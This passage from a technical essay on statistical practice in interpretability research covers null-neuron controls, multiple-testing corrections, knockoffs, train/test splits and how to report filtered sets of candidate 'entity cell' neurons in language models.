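To measure $f$, an experimenter runs neurons that should have no role in the target through the same filter, with the same multipliers, thresholds and number of questions, and records the fraction accepted. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) calls this fraction the "null acceptance rate" and gives an example from physics of how high it can be. Researchers who simplify a complicated system often check whether the simplified description can predict its own future. A description that turns every state into zero predicts its own future perfectly, since zero always follows zero. It passed the check on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, although it contains no information about any of them.

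The most direct choice of irrelevant neurons is matched neurons, whose ablation shifts the state as far as ablating the candidate does. With unmatched neurons, the estimate of $f$ would be close to zero however poor the filter was. A few matched neurons may serve the target themselves, which makes the estimate somewhat too high.

Another source is the candidate list with the targets swapped. For example, the experimenter ablates the Texas neuron and judges it as if it were the candidate for Paris. 200 subjects give 39,800 such mismatches, though pairs like Japan and the Empire of Japan must be excluded. Most of these neurons barely activate on the wrong name, so the experimenter would need to add a shift of the right size by hand.

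A network with random weights is a third source. It stores no facts about Obama, so none of its neurons can serve recall of them. But because there is no recall to damage, the retention score has a denominator close to zero, and noise alone can push the score below any threshold. If many neurons of a random network pass, the filter probably lacks a check that the model could answer correctly before ablation. The pass rate in a random network can help detect this flaw, but it is a poor estimate of $f$ for a trained model.

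The estimate needs a fair number of neurons. If 10 of 200 irrelevant neurons pass, $f$ could be from about 3 to 9 per cent. If none pass, $f$ could still be as high as 1.5 per cent.

Neuroscientists have tested a whole procedure this way. *INTENSE* (2026) is a method for finding neurons in mice that respond to particular behaviours. The researchers ran it with its normal settings on data in which they had destroyed any link between neurons and behaviour, either by shifting the record of behaviour in time or by pairing one mouse's brain activity with another mouse's behaviour. The second is much like giving a neuron the wrong target. They also ran it on simulated neurons with no preferences. Running the full procedure each time catches errors from the ranking as well as from the final test.

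*Null Controls* comes closest to measuring $f$ for an ablation filter, though it tested sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. The researchers trained autoencoders on two small Pythia language models and linked each feature to the next word that was most over-represented when the feature was active. They took the features with the strongest links, removed each one's contribution and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the linked word and at predicting everything else. A feature passed if the loss on the linked word exceeded the loss on everything else by more than 1.96 standard errors. Of 405 features, 45 per cent passed, compared with two (0.5 per cent) of 405 control features matched for activity.

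So this filter almost never accepted a control, but a control with the same overall activity may seldom be active where the word in question appears, which would make it easy to reject. The study also shows that a low null rate at one stage doesn't mean the features accepted there will pass the next. An earlier test, based on the link between feature and word, rejected all 16 artificial features that the researchers built to challenge it, yet more than half of the real features with strong links failed the ablation.

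### From null neurons to p-values

Null neurons can also give each candidate its own p-value. The experimenter picks one number that measures specific damage, such as retention on the control minus retention on the target. For the Obama neuron at a multiplier of −3 it is 0.996 − 0.123 = 0.873. After computing the same number for $B$ null neurons, the experimenter counts the exceedances, meaning the null neurons that do at least as well as the candidate:

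$$p = \frac{1 + \text{exceedances}}{B + 1}.$$

If one of 199 null neurons reaches 0.873, then $p$ = 2/200 = 0.01. Adding 1 to both counts treats the candidate as a member of the null group and prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite sample could justify. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) propose this calculation in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* for interpretability findings generally. They point out that the number of null draws, $B$, limits how small $p$ can get, so with 20 draws it cannot fall below 0.048.

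With 200 candidates, a cutoff of 0.05 would let through about ten irrelevant ones. The Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff by the number of tests, which gives 0.00025 and keeps the chance of even one false pass below 5 per cent. A candidate could reach that value only if it were compared with at least 3,999 null neurons.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the share of accepted candidates that we should expect to be false. The experimenter chooses a target rate $q$, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, and compares the $k$-th with $kq/m$. The procedure then accepts every candidate up to the last one that is at or below its limit. Here are eight invented candidates with $q$ = 10%:

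| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | yes | accept |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.0250 | yes | accept |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.0375 | no | accept |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.0500 | yes | accept |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.0625 | no | reject |
| 6 | 0.090 | 0.0750 | no | reject |
| 7 | 0.300 | 0.0875 | no | reject |
| 8 | 0.700 | 0.1000 | no | reject |

The third candidate exceeds its own limit but is accepted because the fourth is within its limit. An uncorrected cutoff of 0.10 would accept six candidates, and Bonferroni at the same level would accept two.

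For 200 candidates the first limit is 0.0005. With 199 null neurons the smallest possible p-value is 0.005, which meets the limit only from the tenth rank on, so the procedure accepts either no candidates or at least ten. This is not a problem if the effects are as clear as the Obama neuron's, and the choice of correction may then hardly matter. In *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), a study of the structure of neural representations, different corrections gave nearly the same results because the p-values of accepted and rejected candidates differed by several orders of magnitude.

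*Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2019) already treated interpretation as multiple testing, to find which parts of an input matter to a model. There is also a reasonable case against correcting for the number of tests. *INTENSE* kept a fixed cutoff in its first stage because, under a strict correction, the same neuron would pass in a small recording and fail in a large one. This was acceptable because *INTENSE* directly measured the false-positive rate of the whole procedure. A study that neither corrects for the number of tests nor measures its false-positive rate provides no basis for estimating how many of its accepted neurons are false.

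### The dead salmon

Méloux and colleagues take their title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using a standard analysis, the neuroscientists found places in the salmon's brain where the signal predicted the emotional situations. They had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests.

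In one experiment, researchers gave BERT random weights and had it process 300 sentences from film reviews. Although the network was untrained, several of the main directions of variation in its states correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on those states did better than guessing. Correcting for multiple tests can deal with correlations that arise by chance, but the classifier's success may not be due to chance. Even random layers turn "awful" and "superb" into different states, so some information about the review survives.

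The baseline should therefore be random networks rather than guessing. Méloux and colleagues trained classifiers on every layer of the real BERT and on 100 random versions. For film reviews, all the trained layers clearly beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random versions. They note that the other layers may still contain the information. Much of it is already present in the tokens, and the comparison isolates what the trained layers add.

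This matters more for the ranking of neurons than for the ablation. An early-layer neuron with random weights receives a state that mostly represents the current token, so it too will respond steadily to "Obama" across prompts. Computing the stability score on a randomised Qwen2.5-7B would show which layers contain its top neurons. If they are also concentrated in layers 0 to 5, the real candidates appear early mainly because of the architecture and the score rather than training.

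Some methods pass the test. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* examined a method for finding directions in a model's state that play the role of a variable in a proposed algorithm. On a randomly initialised BERT, the method scored below chance. But according to the same page, in earlier work on a different task, its score on a random network rose to 0.64, where chance is 0.5, when the network was very wide compared with its input.

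### Equally good explanations

Méloux and colleagues think that dead salmons are the easy part. They distinguish four ways for an interpretability finding to fail, and each has a version for trust filters:

- Estimation error: the data are too few, as with two questions per subject.
- Misspecification: the method assumes a form that the truth does not have, for instance one neuron per subject when the facts depend on ten.
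- Non-identifiability: several explanations fit the evidence equally well.
- A mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, such as measuring a loss at a multiplier of −3 and concluding that the neuron stores the facts.

More data and stricter cutoffs address only the first. To show why the third is different, they describe a network with an input $X$ that is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation predicts the output perfectly whether it uses only A, only B, or both. This example has no noise for statistics to correct.

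A trust filter would reject both units, because silencing either one leaves the output unchanged. Injection shows that both can affect it. Setting A to 1 when $X$ is 0 makes the output 1, which an explanation based on B alone would not predict. Doing the same with B rules out the explanation based on A alone, so only the explanation that includes both units remains. This is another reason to run injection on rejected candidates.

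The paper argues that correcting for multiple tests, using interventions and preferring simple explanations do not resolve the problem it diagnoses. Interpretability could correct for multiple tests, as neuroscience did after the dead salmon study. Méloux and colleagues agree that a comparison with random networks removes such artefacts, but call this "a very low bar". Interventions measure the effect of ablating a component directly. That effect is well defined, but the claim that the mechanism sits in that component is not, because a redundant path may exist. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either, because A alone and B alone are equally simple, and any rule that treats the two units alike must rank them equally.

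The remaining disagreement is philosophical. Many researchers hope to find the one true algorithm that a network runs. Méloux and colleagues instead regard an explanation as a simplified model that is good or bad for a purpose, such as predicting what an intervention will do. They say that once a researcher fixes the questions, the kinds of explanation allowed and the measure of error, which explanation is best is an objective question. Their own example gives some support to the hope for one true algorithm, because the network really does have two paths and a richer set of interventions reveals them. But nobody knows in advance which interventions would do this in a large model, and they acknowledge that finding them is an open problem.

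### Decoys for features

Knockoffs are another way to control false discoveries. A knockoff is a synthetic decoy for a variable, built to have the same correlations with the other variables but no connection of its own to the outcome. If a real variable predicts the outcome no better than its knockoff, there is no reason to select it.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied the method to the small model Pythia-70M. The task was to classify 4,096 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active features of a sparse autoencoder, made a decoy for each, and trained one classifier on all 1,024 variables. Each feature's score $W$ is the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its decoy's weight.

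An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it. The number of features with strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones have strongly positive scores. The method selects every feature with $W \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest value of $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \text{number with } W \leq -t}{\text{number with } W \geq t} \leq q.$$

With $q$ = 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features qualified. At most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower, because 12 would have made the ratio too large.

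The guarantee depends on the decoys being faithful copies, but Enkhbayar generated them as if the features were normally distributed. Sparse features aren't, and one of the ten highest-scoring features was active on only 5 per cent of the sentences. The method also needs more examples than features, so it covers 512 of the autoencoder's 32,768. The 10 per cent is an average over repetitions, so this particular list could contain more false selections. The paper also goes too far in concluding that the other 75 per cent of the features are noise, because the method limits false selections, not missed ones.

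Even with perfect decoys, selection shows only that a feature is associated with the outcome. Enkhbayar states that this does not imply causal importance. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a more general result. Ordinary prompts move a model's state only in certain directions, and an intervention may move it in another. Two models could therefore behave identically on every prompt but respond differently to the intervention. No score computed from the prompts alone can tell such models apart, however carefully a researcher controls the error rate.

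In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, Google's Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. An association test with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selected 39 features for this task. Zeroing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability. Zeroing the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although it changed the model's state only a quarter as much as zeroing the top-ranked one. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but their broader results agree with it. Where an ablation had an effect, predictions based on association got its direction right in only 17 to 35 per cent of cases, compared with 91 to 97 per cent for predictions from the model's gradients.

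A trust filter should apply the false discovery rate correction to the ablation results. The p-values from null neurons are based on the effects of intervention, so a false discovery rate computed from them applies to claims about neurons' causal effects.

### Selecting and measuring on the same questions

All these error rates are valid only if the data used to judge a neuron did not also help to choose it. If they did, the measured effects will be too large. Suppose that ablating any one of 200 neurons truly lowers retention by 0.3, but the measured loss has a standard deviation of 0.2 because there are few questions. A rule that requires a loss of at least 0.5 will accept about 32 neurons, with an average measured loss of 0.6. On new questions their average loss would be about 0.3, the same as for the rejected neurons, because only chance separated the two groups.

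Yona and colleagues avoid one form of this problem by ranking neurons on one set of prompts and ablating them on another. But they appear to use the same two questions per subject for both the filter and the later injection test. If so, they tested injection on questions they had already used to choose the neurons.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, use the standard remedy that neuroscientists recommend against "double-dipping". They looked for neurons that help a model choose true answers over false ones, using 790 two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They used one half of the questions to select neurons that contributed strongly to right answers, and the other half to test whether those neurons' average contributions were above zero, with a Bonferroni correction.

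They then set the selected neurons to zero. Suppressing equal numbers of random neurons changed TruthfulQA accuracy by less than one percentage point. These are the results for three of their six models, in per cent before and after suppression. TriviaQA and MMLU test general knowledge.

| Model | Neurons suppressed | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 37 | 62.2 → 43.3 | 70.2 → 62.4 | 61.3 → 53.9 |
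| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35 | 65.7 → 58.6 | 63.5 → 62.9 | 62.1 → 62.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 655 | 50.8 → 49.4 | 60.1 → 59.5 | 50.8 → 28.1 |

Li and colleagues take the losses on the other tests as a sign that the neurons support truthfulness in general. But in OLMo, suppressing them lowered the score by 23 points on MMLU and by barely more than one on TruthfulQA, where the model was already close to chance. That looks more like general damage, and a trust filter that used MMLU as a control would have rejected the set.

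The split also protects less than it seems to. The paper does not say that the accuracies come only from the second half of the questions. The researchers set one selection threshold by hand for each model, partly based on how much suppression affected performance, which lets the outcome influence the selection again. The ten repetitions behind their significance test reshuffle the order of the two answers but use the same questions, so a significant result shows that the drop doesn't depend on the order, but doesn't show that it would recur on other questions.

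A trust filter could follow the same design more strictly. The experimenter would use 100 subjects to choose the multiplier and the thresholds, then freeze them. For each of the other 100 subjects, the experimenter would use half of the questions to decide whether the neuron passes and the other half to measure the size of its effect. The null neurons would go through the same steps. The two halves must contain different facts. "Who is Barack Obama's wife?" and "Who is Barack Obama married to?" test the same fact, so they must go in the same half.

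## How to report a filtered set

A report on a filtered set has to state the denominator of each percentage and describe the filter well enough for readers to judge which candidates it removed. In Yona and colleagues' study, injection recovered 69 answers, which is a success rate of either 63 per cent or 26 per cent, depending on the denominator.

### One experiment, several success rates

The study starts with 200 subjects and narrows them down in stages:

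| Stage | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects, each with one candidate neuron | 200 | – |
| Subjects whose neuron passed the filter | 131 | 65.5% |
| Questions about those subjects, two each | 262 | – |
| Questions that the unmodified model could answer | 109 | 41.6% |
| Questions with a right answer after injection | 69 | 63.3% |

In the last two rows, an answer counts as correct if it is among the model's five most likely tokens. The 63 per cent leaves out 153 questions that the model could not answer even with the real name. Excluding them makes sense when testing whether injection works, because a neuron can't retrieve a fact that the model doesn't have. Counting them as failures gives 26 per cent of all 262 questions. This figure is more useful to someone who picks an accepted subject, asks one of these questions and wants to know the chance of a right answer.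 Also counting the 138 questions about rejected subjects as failures would lower it to 17 per cent.

The results by subject have the same problem. With a single neuron injected, Yona and colleagues count 41 successes out of 79 in one place and 74 out of 131 in another. The 79 appear to be the accepted subjects with at least one answerable question. There were 109 such questions, so 30 of these subjects must have had two and 49 had one. The other 33 successes seem to come from the 52 accepted subjects with no answerable question, which is possible because the rule for subjects measures success relative to the real name.

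Allowing up to five neurons raises the count from 74 to 75. Dividing 75 by all 200 subjects gives 37.5 per cent, which counts the 69 rejected subjects as failures although nobody tested injection on them. If injection had worked for all 69, the share would be 72 per cent. The 37.5 per cent is therefore the actual share that passed both tests, but a lower limit on how often injection could succeed.

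| Figure | What it can be used for |
|---|---|
| 131 of 200 (66%) | How many candidates the filter keeps |
| 69 of 109 questions (63%) | How well injection works when the model knows the answer |
| 69 of 262 questions (26%) | How often injection gives a right answer for an accepted subject |
| 41 of 79 subjects (52%) | How often one neuron is enough when the model knows at least one answer |
| 74 of 131 subjects (56%) | How often an accepted neuron also meets the injection rule by itself |
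| 75 of 200 subjects (37.5%) | How often the whole procedure yields a neuron, or a small group, that passes both tests |

The choice of denominator matters most when comparing models. Out of all 200 subjects, the whole procedure succeeded for 11.5 per cent in OLMo-7B and 37.5 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. Among accepted subjects only, injection succeeded for 62 per cent in OLMo and 57 per cent in Qwen, which makes OLMo look slightly better even though the filter accepted only 37 of its subjects. A strict filter can make any later success rate look good because it passes on only the clearest cases. If a study kept 20 of its 200 subjects and 18 of them passed the next test, it could report a success rate of 90 per cent, although only 9 per cent of all its subjects had passed both stages.

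### What to put in the report

Differences in method can make two sound studies seem to contradict each other. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper found that both were partly right but not comparable, because of how the experiments were done. Biologists faced a similar problem with microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once, and agreed on the minimum that every report must contain. For a trust filter, that minimum would include the following.

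A report on a filtered set starts with the exact filtering rule, including its thresholds, the range of multipliers and the reason for choosing that range. Ideally the researchers fix all of this before looking at the results. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a claim which misses a numerical bar set in advance has failed in a specific way, and that researchers can't quietly replace it with a weaker claim. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a model retains during training, committed every prediction and threshold to version control before the relevant data existed or before the researchers read it. It then published a ledger that marks each prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. A prediction is unscoreable if its measurement failed a validity check, and it is never changed to a pass or a failure later.

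A trust filter also needs the third verdict, "unscoreable", because ablation can't show whether a neuron matters if the model couldn't answer the questions about the subject beforehand. If Yona and colleagues used the same questions for ablation as for injection, requiring at least one answerable question would have split their 131 passes into 79 passes and 52 unscoreable cases. Some of the 69 rejections would probably have become unscoreable too.

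The report should name the control for every target and say when the researchers chose it. It should also give the null pass rate, which readers need to estimate how many accepted neurons are false. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) is a good model for reporting comparisons with random neurons. It ablated the neurons associated with each of 16 concepts and compared the damage with that from 320 random sets. At the end of training, 8 of the 16 did more damage than every random set. The paper states that 320 sets cannot give a p-value below 1/321, and it bases its main claim on the 16 concepts together. A claim about any single concept is barely possible with 320 sets, because correcting for 16 tests requires the smallest p-value to be no more than 0.05/16, or 0.003125, and 1/321 is 0.003115.

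For each candidate, accepted or rejected, the report should give the measured loss on the target and on the controls. A yes or no hides the difference between a neuron that barely failed and one that did nothing. With the measurements, readers can apply their own thresholds and see how much the list changes. Later tests should also cover the rejected candidates, so that readers can see the results without the filter. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) illustrates what remains unknown without such testing. Its checks caught several misleading measurements but were never tried on a collection of effects known to be real. The paper acknowledges that the checks may suppress real effects, and that there is no estimate of how many faulty measurements they missed.

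Overlap between neurons matters because there can be more passes than distinct neurons, and because a close runner-up might also have passed. Readers also need to know whether the same questions were used both to decide which candidates passed and to measure the effect.

Finally, the report should include results from models where the method did poorly. Barez and colleagues point out that an intervention that works in one model may not transfer to another. A reader who sees only the most successful model can't tell whether the finding applies to language models in general or only to one family.

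Yona and colleagues do several of these things well. They list all 69 rejected candidates, so readers can look for patterns in the failures. They report weak results in four other models under the heading "Lack of Generalization Across Model Families". They also state the main limits of their questions, metrics and injection test.

### A control pair chosen later

Yona and colleagues disclose that they switched to London as the target and Paris as the control in Qwen3-8B because the Obama–Trump comparison was noisy, so readers know how to interpret the result. The London curve is evidence that at least one neuron in the model has a fairly selective effect, but it doesn't show how selective the model's neurons usually are, because the researchers chose the pair for its clear curves.

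The disclosure could go further. The paper plots the London–Paris curves but not the noisy Obama–Trump ones, and it doesn't report how many other pairs the researchers tried. That number affects how surprising a clean result is. If one pair in ten looks clean by chance, a researcher who tries ten pairs has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. A stronger report would show both pairs, give the number tried, and include results for a few dozen new pairs drawn at random from the list.

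*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that registering a plan in advance matters more when experiments are cheap, because researchers can try many versions and report the best. This is its reply to the objection that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anybody can run it again. Ablation curves are also quick and cheap to produce, so the same argument applies to them. The paper recommends labelling unplanned findings as exploratory and confirming them in a follow-up planned in advance, which makes them more credible than if the researchers had presented them as expected all along.

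### The "Dead Salmons" workflow

Méloux and colleagues propose a reporting workflow for interpretability in general. Applied to the entity-cell study, it would run roughly as follows:

1. Define the task. This means the behaviour and the prompts, the questions that an explanation must answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and the measure of error. Here the behaviour is recall of facts about 200 subjects, the questions concern what ablation and injection will do, and the explanations allowed are single neurons.
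2. Report how much error remains with the best explanation allowed. Injection failed on 40 of the 109 answerable questions even at the best of nine strengths, which is a rough measure of how far single neurons fall short.
3. Ask whether the evidence singles out one explanation. If several neurons fit equally well, report all of them instead of picking one.
4. Give the uncertainty, for example by resampling the questions or repeating the analysis with other settings.
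5. Compare the result with suitable nulls, such as a network with random weights or shuffled labels.
6. State the scope of the claim, the assumptions behind it and the alternatives that remain open.

Step 1 lets researchers choose a task that favours their preferred explanation. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but ask researchers to report the choice so that readers can treat it as an assumption. For example, a study that considers only single neurons assumes that one neuron per subject is the right form of explanation. Méloux and colleagues also show that dropping difficult questions doesn't help single out an explanation. When at least one explanation answers every question perfectly, removing questions never reduces the number of perfect explanations. If Yona and colleagues had omitted injection, their ablation results would have been compatible with more accounts of what the neurons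 do.

The workflow is easier than it sounds. Researchers don't need to write the task in formal notation, but they should be able to say what it is if asked. For an existing model, several of the nulls take a single run or less, and resampling can reuse stored activations. A list of 200 verdicts still needs many more null draws than a single finding.

They exempt exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them, as well as studies of what people understand from an explanation and systems that don't fit their causal framework. The exemption for exploratory work makes sense for part of the entity-cell study. Yona and colleagues tried to change the model's answer about Obama's spouse by adding an optimised vector to its state in the layer of the Obama neuron. They call this exploratory and describe it as a single case, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for a general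 result. Ranking half a million neurons to find candidates is also exploratory. But the filter tests each candidate by classifying it as trustworthy or not, so the exemption shouldn't cover it. Since one paper can contain both kinds of work, the label "exploratory" should be applied to individual results.

### Choosing the wording

The same 131 passes can support a modest sentence or an ambitious one:

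| Wording | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| "131 genuine entity cells" | No. The null pass rate is unknown, and the passes belong to 129 different neurons. |
| "131 neurons necessary for recall about their subjects" | Not as it stands. The published effect is at a multiplier of −3, not with the neuron silenced. |
| "66 per cent of subjects have a neuron of their own" | No. The filter tested one neuron per subject, and few controls ruled out neurons shared with related subjects. |
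| "131 of 200 entity–neuron pairs passed this rule" | Yes, provided that the rule is stated beside it. |

The last wording counts pairs instead of neurons, includes the total of 200, and describes a pass as an experimental result rather than a property of the neuron. It is still incomplete for this study because the paper does not give the thresholds. A fuller version would be: "In Qwen2.5-7B, 131 of 200 entity–neuron pairs, involving 129 neurons, passed automated checks for sensitivity to negative ablation and for collapse. We do not know how often irrelevant neurons would pass."

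In their discussion, Yona and colleagues call the neurons necessary for recall "in this protocol", which usefully limits the claim. In their abstract, however, they say that activating a single neuron is enough to recover correct knowledge for most entities. This is true of the accepted subjects (74 of 131) and barely true of those with an answerable question (41 of 79), but those 74 subjects are only 37 per cent of the original 200. "Most accepted entities" would have been accurate.

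Calling a neuron an "entity cell" is also a claim about its meaning. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a study of attention heads, warns against assigning such meanings. A component may not have the role researchers give it, even if it matters to a behaviour, carries readable information, and undoes the damage from ablation when restored. The paper recommends interventions that test the proposed role directly. Injection is such a test for entity cells, so the name is easier to defend for the neurons that passed it than for all 131.

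Lin and Liu propose that papers number the assumptions behind their causal claims. Researchers would state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and what strategy supports it. In the main text, they would explain why each assumption is plausible, what finding would count against it, and how the conclusions would change if it were false. One assumption Lin and Liu list for ablation is that it removes all of the information in question. Negative ablation removes none, so a claim that a neuron is necessary would need a separate result with the neuron silenced. If recall survived silencing, that would count against the claim.

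Lin and Liu also report that none of 30 papers had a dedicated section on such assumptions, but their coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, where no such section could appear. Their audit of ten papers is better evidence because it searched the main texts. They concede that authors might fill these sections with boilerplate.

### A template for the entity-cell study

The template below combines these items. Its entries are for Qwen2.5-7B unless otherwise noted. Lan and colleagues caution that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and researchers could fill in every row and still use poor controls.

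| Item | Entity-cell study |
|---|---|
| Claim | Causal: suppressing a neuron damages recall about one subject |
| Subjects | 200, chosen partly by type and partly by popularity |
| Candidates | The top-ranked neuron for each subject; 197 different neurons |
| Prompts for ranking | Unclear: the paper gives both 2 and 100 per subject |
| Multipliers | From 1 to −3 in 20 steps |
| Multiplier that decides the verdict | Not reported |
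| Thresholds for target, control and collapse | Not reported |
| Controls | Trump for Obama; not reported for most other subjects |
| Controls changed later | London–Paris presented for Qwen3-8B because Obama–Trump was noisy; number of pairs tried not reported |
| Null pass rate | Not reported |
| Accepted | 131 of 200 pairs; 129 different neurons |
| Rejected | 69 pairs, all listed |
| Effect sizes | Obama 0.123 and Trump 0.996 at −3; not reported for each candidate |
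| Answerable questions | 109 of 262 for accepted subjects; not reported for rejected ones |
| Injection, accepted subjects | 69 of 109 answerable questions; 74 of 131 subjects with one neuron; best of nine strengths |
| Injection, rejected subjects | Not reported |
| Overlap | Three neurons each rank first for two subjects; separate ablation of runners-up not reported |
| Data splits | Separate prompts for ranking; the filter and injection appear to share questions |
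| Other models | 123 passes in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct; 33 to 40 in four models from other families, with injection succeeding for 5 to 23 |
| Exploratory results | London–Paris in Qwen3-8B (not labelled as exploratory); changing the answer about Obama's spouse (labelled) |
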